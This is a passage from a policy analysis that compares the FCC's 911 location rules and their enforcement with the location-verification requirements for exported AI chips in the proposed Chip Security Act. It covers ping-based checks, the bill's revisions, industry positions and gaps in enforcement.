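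In its petition to the Supreme Court, T-Mobile (2026) also disputes what counts as CPNI and how the FCC applied the legal cap on penalties. The FCC asked the Court not to take the case (Neenan, 2026, *FCC to Supreme Court*). The justices were due to consider the petition on 4 December 2026, according to the docket for *Sprint Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026).

### What the ruling means for 911 fines

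The FCC uses the same procedure to fine carriers that break the 911 rules, so the ruling covers those fines too. A carrier that misses a location deadline can refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that enforcing a contested fine depends in practice on whether the Justice Department sues. The firm also expects the FCC to face more pressure to act within the one-year limit that generally applies to its cases.

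The need to persuade a jury probably matters most in cases about accuracy. Proving that a carrier missed a handset quota only requires counting phones, and the carrier's own reports may be enough. To show that positions in a county were too inaccurate, the government would need test calls from known points and experts to explain them. Much of the best evidence about height accuracy is in confidential test reports.

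Consent decrees still bind the carriers that sign them, and the FCC has used them to settle most of its large 911 location cases. A carrier has less reason to accept an expensive settlement if it knows it can safely ignore a fine, but few carriers would want to explain to a jury why an ambulance could not find a caller. The FCC may also consider the facts behind an unpaid fine when it decides other matters, such as mergers, although the carrier can contest those facts again.

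### Limits on data held for 911

The indoor rules added to the protections in section 222 because they required carriers to handle more revealing data, including home addresses and floor numbers. The strictest protections applied to the NEAD, the planned database of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. Its operators had to give the FCC a privacy and security plan and name an administrator responsible for it. Carriers had to certify that they would use the database only for 911 unless the law required otherwise.

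Carriers that obtain addresses without using the National Emergency Address Database (NEAD) must also certify that they and their suppliers will use the data only for 911, unless the customer expressly consents or the law requires another use. These carriers do not need a detailed plan like the one required for the NEAD, which had the most demanding privacy rules but shut down in 2020. In July 2020 the FCC told carriers to protect emergency location data from the time they work out the position until they deliver it to the call centre.

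Two advocacy groups asked the FCC to close this gap in comments filed in June 2025, Public Knowledge and EPIC's *In re* (2025). They supported the agency's proposals for more accurate and useful locations but wanted it to consult further on privacy before adopting them. They asked for:

- the NEAD protections to cover any database that holds callers' addresses
- explicit privacy duties for outside companies that handle the data
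- the removal of personal details from test data
- no repeal of the NEAD privacy rules without a replacement

The first request is the most persuasive, because the risk to a caller is the same no matter which company's database holds the address. The FCC had already asked whether to delete the NEAD rules, so what should replace them was a practical question.

The groups argued less convincingly that sending a caller's height above ground as well as above the ellipsoid would double the amount of sensitive height data. Anyone who has the caller's horizontal position and one height can calculate the other from free terrain maps. A floor number reveals more, especially alongside a street address.

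They also suggested a single set of privacy rules for carriers, call centres, emergency responders and suppliers. This would be harder, because call centres answer to state and local authorities and section 222 does not bind them directly. Carriers could also repeat T-Mobile's general objection to new regulation.

### Which harms came from the 911 rules

A mobile network has to know roughly where a phone is to connect its calls. This was already true in 1996, so carriers could have sold the locations of the cell sites customers' phones were using even if the FCC had never adopted a 911 rule. The Missouri sheriff's searches are therefore weak evidence against the rules unless the positions came from Phase II systems.

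Phase II required carriers to be able to obtain a phone's precise location. If customers had bought GPS phones only for navigation, the phone and its apps would have had its position, but the carrier would not necessarily have received it. Network-based solutions could also locate phones that had no GPS. The additional harm from precise location is greatest where cell sites are far apart, because the cell site alone then reveals little about which house a person is visiting.

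If the rules brought GPS to American CDMA and iDEN phones several years early, they also exposed those customers to its misuse earlier. This matters less for the location-data sales revealed in 2018, because by then GPS had spread to most phones for commercial reasons as well. AT&T and T-Mobile also sold customers' locations, although they had met the 911 rules mainly with network equipment and had not been subject to the general handset quotas. The trade in location data therefore did not depend on the quotas. Phase II itself may still have made the data more valuable, and comparing these carriers cannot rule that out because Phase II applied to all of them.

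The 911 rules also led to some of the legal protection for location data. In the 911 Act, Congress required express consent for the use of this data, with an exception that lets carriers send callers' positions to 911 call centres.

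## Location checks for AI chips compared with the 911 rules

Congress may soon require location checks for the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get them there. Under the proposed Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to verify whether exported chips have ended up in China or another barred country. Like Phase II, the bill specifies a result and leaves the method for later, but people holding smuggled chips, unlike 911 callers, don't want to be found.

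### How restricted chips reach China

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the manufacturing happens outside the country. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes this point in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

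Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The true total would be twice the known one if half of all smuggling is still hidden, and ten times the known one if 90 percent is.

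Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries' trade records can also disagree for other reasons. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified further likely routes, including purchases by universities. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, no longer disputes that smuggling occurs. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

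### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that the chips would not reach the Chinese military.

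The committee's text gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. In June, Huizenga filed a similar text for the House version of the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others the department adds. It accepts several kinds of mechanism:

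- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements by a reliable company, usually an American one, that it can account for all its chips and has kept secure control of them
- signals between the chip and a trusted server that limit where the chip can be
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The Commerce Department would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Under Phase II, by contrast, each carrier chose its own technology. Congress would give the department a performance-based rule, but the department could then require companies to use a particular technology.

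Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, and a chip holder that knows when auditors are coming can hide what they would find. The objection is sound, though Rehman has no legal background. The department could address it by requiring surprise visits.

The bill became weaker in several ways as it moved through Congress. The table draws on Rehman's comparison of the 2025 and March 2026 versions and on the text Huizenga filed in June.

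| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Extent of the requirement | | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as it agrees with the department's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
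| If the study supports them | The department must require them | The department may require them | The department may require them |

The change to the reports matters most because, under the June wording, the department could require companies to check their chips without requiring them to tell BIS when a check fails.

Shao (2026), in a law journal note, calls the bill well-intentioned but poorly framed, and criticises its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms. The first criticism is reasonable, since the bill gives no figure for "reliable" or "significant confidence". The second is harder to defend for the June text, which treats any violation as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, so an exporter could be fined up to $60 million for an illegal $30 million shipment. The fines for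 missing the 911 handset deadline were not tied to the value of the phones.

By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and that Scott's was the last approval they needed.

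As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text, so it was unclear which version of the location requirement would survive. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one is likely to become law. But Congress dropped another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's package after Nvidia lobbied against it.

### What the timing of a reply can prove

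The bill's third kind of mechanism is called ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number keeps anyone from reusing an old reply. The time sets a limit on the chip's distance from the server:

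d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal, T is the round-trip time, and p is the time the chip needs to process the request. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre, so each millisecond of the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds and the server sets p to zero, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

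The chip is usually much closer than the distance limit the server calculates, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment delays signals. If a chip is 500 kilometres away but the cable route is 700 kilometres long, the signal needs at least 7 milliseconds to get there and back, and the server can only conclude that the chip is within 700 kilometres. Someone who wants to deceive the server can add delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look closer would require signals to travel faster than is physically possible.

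Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a trusted server in the same city expects a reply within 10 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore can reply in one or two. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and more than 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which radio links approach. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip that signed it is not in Shenzhen, whatever its owner does to the network.

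A late reply shows much less, because a reply from Singapore could also take 30 milliseconds on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, since one fast reply is enough. If it subtracts more processing time (p) than the chip needs, it draws the circle too small and may clear a chip that is outside it.

A phone's distance from a single GSM cell site was of little use to an ambulance crew. For an export check, one server can be enough, because the chip's exact position doesn't matter if the whole circle around the server in which it could be lies outside China. This is harder near the border. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds, and a server much farther away could not rule out China by itself.

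The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone copied the key, a device near the server could answer for a chip in another country, and the timing would look right. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, still judges delay-based checks the most promising approach. It considers them much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and finds that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap in the near future.

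### What CSET found

Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's assessment in 2026. They compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation. For geolocation, they considered GPS, ping-based checks, and estimates from the networks a chip connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

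Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods were not secure enough, and that some were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the criteria. That would resemble the FCC's approach to Phase II, but with security as an explicit condition.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of ping-based checks and physical inspections, estimating how many diverted chips each method would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The simulations are strong evidence about which method is more cost-effective under the assumptions the researchers tried, but they do not show that either method would find most smuggled chips. Feldgoise said it was unknowable how much smuggling the added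 cost would deter. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors could follow up on chips that fail a check.

Ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a summary of CSET's findings in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of signals in fibre, 32 kilometres corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. The checks therefore can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip.

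### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions.

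Nvidia's own product is better evidence than either statement. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the type of chip it sells for AI. It also said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to customers that refused.

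This largely refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible. It is fairer to call tracking untested, because voluntary use by Nvidia's customers doesn't show how well the software would work against people trying to defeat it. The 100,000 chips are also fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have brought into China in two years. In 1996 the wireless industry objected, in much the same way, that nobody had commercially demonstrated phone location. The carriers were wrong about phone location in general, although they were right about several specific technologies.

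### The two rules side by side

The June text does not mention the 911 rules, so the comparison is this report's own analogy, not a model Congress has adopted. The table uses the June text because it is the later of the two 2026 versions.

| | 911 location rules | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Mobile carriers | Commerce Department regulations would settle this; chip designers are within reach |
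| Control over the device | A carrier decides which phones to activate | No one has to approve a chip before it runs |
| Precision | 50 to 300 metres horizontally, 3 metres vertically | Enough to tell whether a chip is in a barred country |
| Measure of success | Share of calls within a set distance | "Reliable verification", with no figure |
| Devices already in use | 95 percent of phones location-capable by the end of 2005, for carriers with handset-based solutions | Covered only if someone exports or transfers them again |
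| Suppliers | Several phone manufacturers, using chips from Qualcomm, SiRF and others | A few American designers, led by Nvidia |
| Who acts on the data | Thousands of local call centres | BIS |

### An owner who does not want to be found

A 911 caller cooperates with the location system. The caller has switched the phone on, placed the call and stayed within reach of a network, and will usually give an address if possible. Most of the errors come from trees, walls and distant cell sites rather than from anyone trying to defeat a test, so an engineer who measures them today can expect similar errors next year.

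GPS suits a cooperative 911 caller, but the holder of a diverted chip can study a location check and adapt to it. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals that reach its antenna, and the holder controls the antenna. A ping-based check is hundreds of times less precise, but it relies on a physical limit that the holder can't change.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a location check for chips. The FCC could accept a system that gave the wrong location for 5 percent of callers, because those errors fell by chance and the other 95 percent still benefited. If smugglers have diverted 5 percent of exported chips, a check could correctly locate 95 percent of all chips and still miss every diverted one.

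Chip location checks also have to count missing answers differently from the 911 tests. The FCC's testing guidelines left failed calls out of the accuracy score. If a regulator did the same with chips, the easiest way to pass would be to disconnect the smuggled ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 exported chips answer, all from permitted countries. The score among those that answered is 100 percent, even if the other 100 are all in China. The check therefore works only if failing to answer has consequences. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) says software should let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, and by that standard an owner who offers no proof has not passed.

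Designers of emergency systems have had to deal with false locations too. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published RFC 7378, *Trustworthy Location*, by Hannes Tschofenig, Henning Schulzrinne and Bernard Aboba. It covers emergency calls made over the internet, where the caller's device may supply its own position. A hoax caller can use a false position to send responders, or even armed police, to someone else's address. The document describes four kinds of deception: inventing a place, reusing an old position, copying another person's position, and swapping positions with an accomplice.

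Its remedies all rely on a party other than the caller. A location server can sign the position, the call centre can fetch the position directly from that server, or the network operator's equipment can add it to the call. A ping-based check similarly relies on a trusted server, which times the chip's replies itself instead of using a location reported by the chip. The random number guards against the reuse of old replies, and the chip's key makes it harder for one chip to answer for another.

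A telephone company usually has no interest in helping a hoax caller, but the holder of a smuggled chip may run the whole data centre around it, including its network. A hoax also requires a call, which gives the call centre something to examine and perhaps a number to ring back, whereas a smuggler can stay silent. However, BIS can treat a doubtful chip as suspect until the owner accounts for it, while a call centre has to take most doubtful calls seriously because someone could die if it ignored a real one.

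### The right country instead of the right building

An error of 32 kilometres is more than 600 times the 50-metre limit for handset-based solutions. A location that imprecise would be useless to an ambulance crew, but it is enough to show that a chip in Singapore or Frankfurt is not in China. The precision a check needs depends on the distance to the nearest barred country, so the department could reasonably demand more precision in northern Vietnam than in Germany, and the June text would let it. The FCC, by contrast, stopped carriers in 2010 from using good results in one place to make up for bad ones in another.

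Knowing which country a chip is in doesn't show whether a Chinese company is renting it remotely, or whether the buyer has passed it to an unapproved company a few streets away. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two measures in the defence package, targets remote access. The Chip Security Act would leave most of that problem to other laws.

### Two kinds of error to measure

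A rule based on "reliable verification" needs at least two figures: the share of diverted chips the check misses and the share of legitimate chips it wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure would not show how often each error occurs.

The department could measure the second share by running the check on chips at known sites, much as the indoor test beds did with phones. To estimate the first, it would also have to pay experts to try to defeat the check. The June text takes a step toward this by requiring the department, when it studies stronger mechanisms, to estimate what it would cost to tamper with them or get around them on a large scale. The 911 rules never needed such an estimate, but it is a sensible measure for chips because a check that costs more to defeat than the chips are worth will stop most smugglers even if it isn't perfect.

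### Whether anyone can refuse to activate a chip

The 911 rules worked through carriers, which every phone depended on. A carrier could refuse to activate a new model that lacked location capability, and a phone that no carrier would activate was of little use. The FCC's quotas relied on this control over activation.

An AI chip doesn't need a subscription, and its buyer can run it in a closed data centre with no connection to its designer. The June text also does not direct the department to require a "kill switch", or a geofence that stops the chip from working in the wrong place. A failed location check would therefore provide information but would not stop the chip.

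The government's control comes earlier, at export, when BIS can refuse a licence or penalise the seller. Chip designers also have some influence after the sale, because customers want repairs, new software and the next generation of chips. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds relies on that influence. It should work well on a company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but poorly on one that got its chips from a smuggler and never dealt with Nvidia.

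According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would give someone roughly the control over chips that carriers have over phones. It would also create a new way for mistakes or attacks to shut down legitimate data centres, a risk that phone activation never posed on the same scale.

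The June text improves on the 911 rules in one respect. It exempts companies that only manufacture chips for others, but not those that design them, so the department could impose duties directly on Nvidia. The FCC had to pressure carriers and hope they could influence Nokia and Motorola.

### Chips already abroad or outside the bill

The Chip Security Act has no counterpart to the 95 percent requirement for phones already in use. It would cover chips exported after the rule takes effect, but it would cover chips already abroad only when someone re-exports them or transfers them within a country. It would not cover the roughly 450,000 chips that smugglers may already have brought into China.

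Designers could send new software to some chips already in use. But owners of Nextel phones were slow to install even a free repair, and the holder of a diverted chip has a reason to refuse an update. Older chips may also lack the features the software needs. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports signed reports from the GPU only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H200, one generation older than Blackwell. The June text does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location verification, so the department might rely on audits and company statements for older models. The 911 rules did not require new hardware either, but carriers that chose GPS had to get GPS hardware into their customers' phones.

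The bill also excludes ordinary central processors, chips not meant for data centres, and chips that mainly route network traffic, so it does not cover laptops and games consoles. The exemption for chips inside the United States is more troublesome, because a shell company could buy chips in California and ship them directly to China without going through a legal export, which would require a location-checking mechanism.

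Most of this gap would close if designers put the same software on every chip in every market. Sprint told the FCC in 2000 that the only reliable way to meet local handset quotas was to sell GPS phones everywhere. Chip designers might likewise decide to use the same software everywhere, though nothing in the June text would require it.

### A few suppliers and many possible buyers

A handful of American companies design most of the chips, so the department would have few parties to deal with. One decision by Nvidia could bring location checks to more data centres than years of negotiation with smaller firms. But the carriers' experience with Apple and Google shows that when a rule depends on one or two suppliers, the regulator has to rely heavily on what they say is possible and on tests they prefer to keep confidential.

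Unlike the American carriers, the chip designers can also argue that they could lose customers to foreign competitors. A data centre in Malaysia could buy chips from a designer outside the United States if the American ones became too intrusive, but no one in the United States could escape the 911 rules by choosing a foreign mobile network. To allow for this, the June text would let the Commerce Department waive any of the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the competing foreign chips.

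To waive the rule, the department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Those requirements are demanding, but the waiver could lift the whole rule with no time limit. The FCC's Phase II waivers, by contrast, usually covered one carrier at a time and set new deadlines.

### Who follows up a failed check

Unlike 911 positions, chip location data would go to a single national agency, if companies had to report it at all. To ease concerns about government surveillance, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, said that under the 2025 version companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But a chip that merely stops responding may not count as credible evidence, so companies could choose not to report the most useful warning sign.

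The June text would let the department keep its own record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory. The privacy risk is smaller than with phones, because tracking a chip reveals the location of a company's equipment rather than a person's movements. Some governments and companies would still object to a US agency holding a list of their data centres.

BIS would also need enough staff to investigate the alerts. Suppose exporters ship a million chips, smugglers divert 5,000, and all the diverted chips stop responding to location checks. If 2 percent of the legitimate chips also fail to respond because of faults, storage or maintenance, BIS receives 24,900 alerts, and only about one in five concerns a diverted chip. If smugglers divert 50,000, BIS receives 69,000 alerts, and almost three-quarters concern diverted chips. Nobody knows which case is closer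 to the truth. Because chips are kept together in large numbers, one visit could resolve many alerts.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the federal government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the money. Even if BIS spent all of it following up a single round of 24,900 alerts, it would have less than $500 per alert. That seems low for an agency whose inspectors have to travel abroad and need the cooperation of other governments.

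A dispatcher who receives an accurate location can send an ambulance within minutes. When a chip fails a location check, BIS can question the exporter, inspect the site where the chip should be, and block further sales to the buyer, but it has no practical way to recover a chip that is already in Shenzhen.
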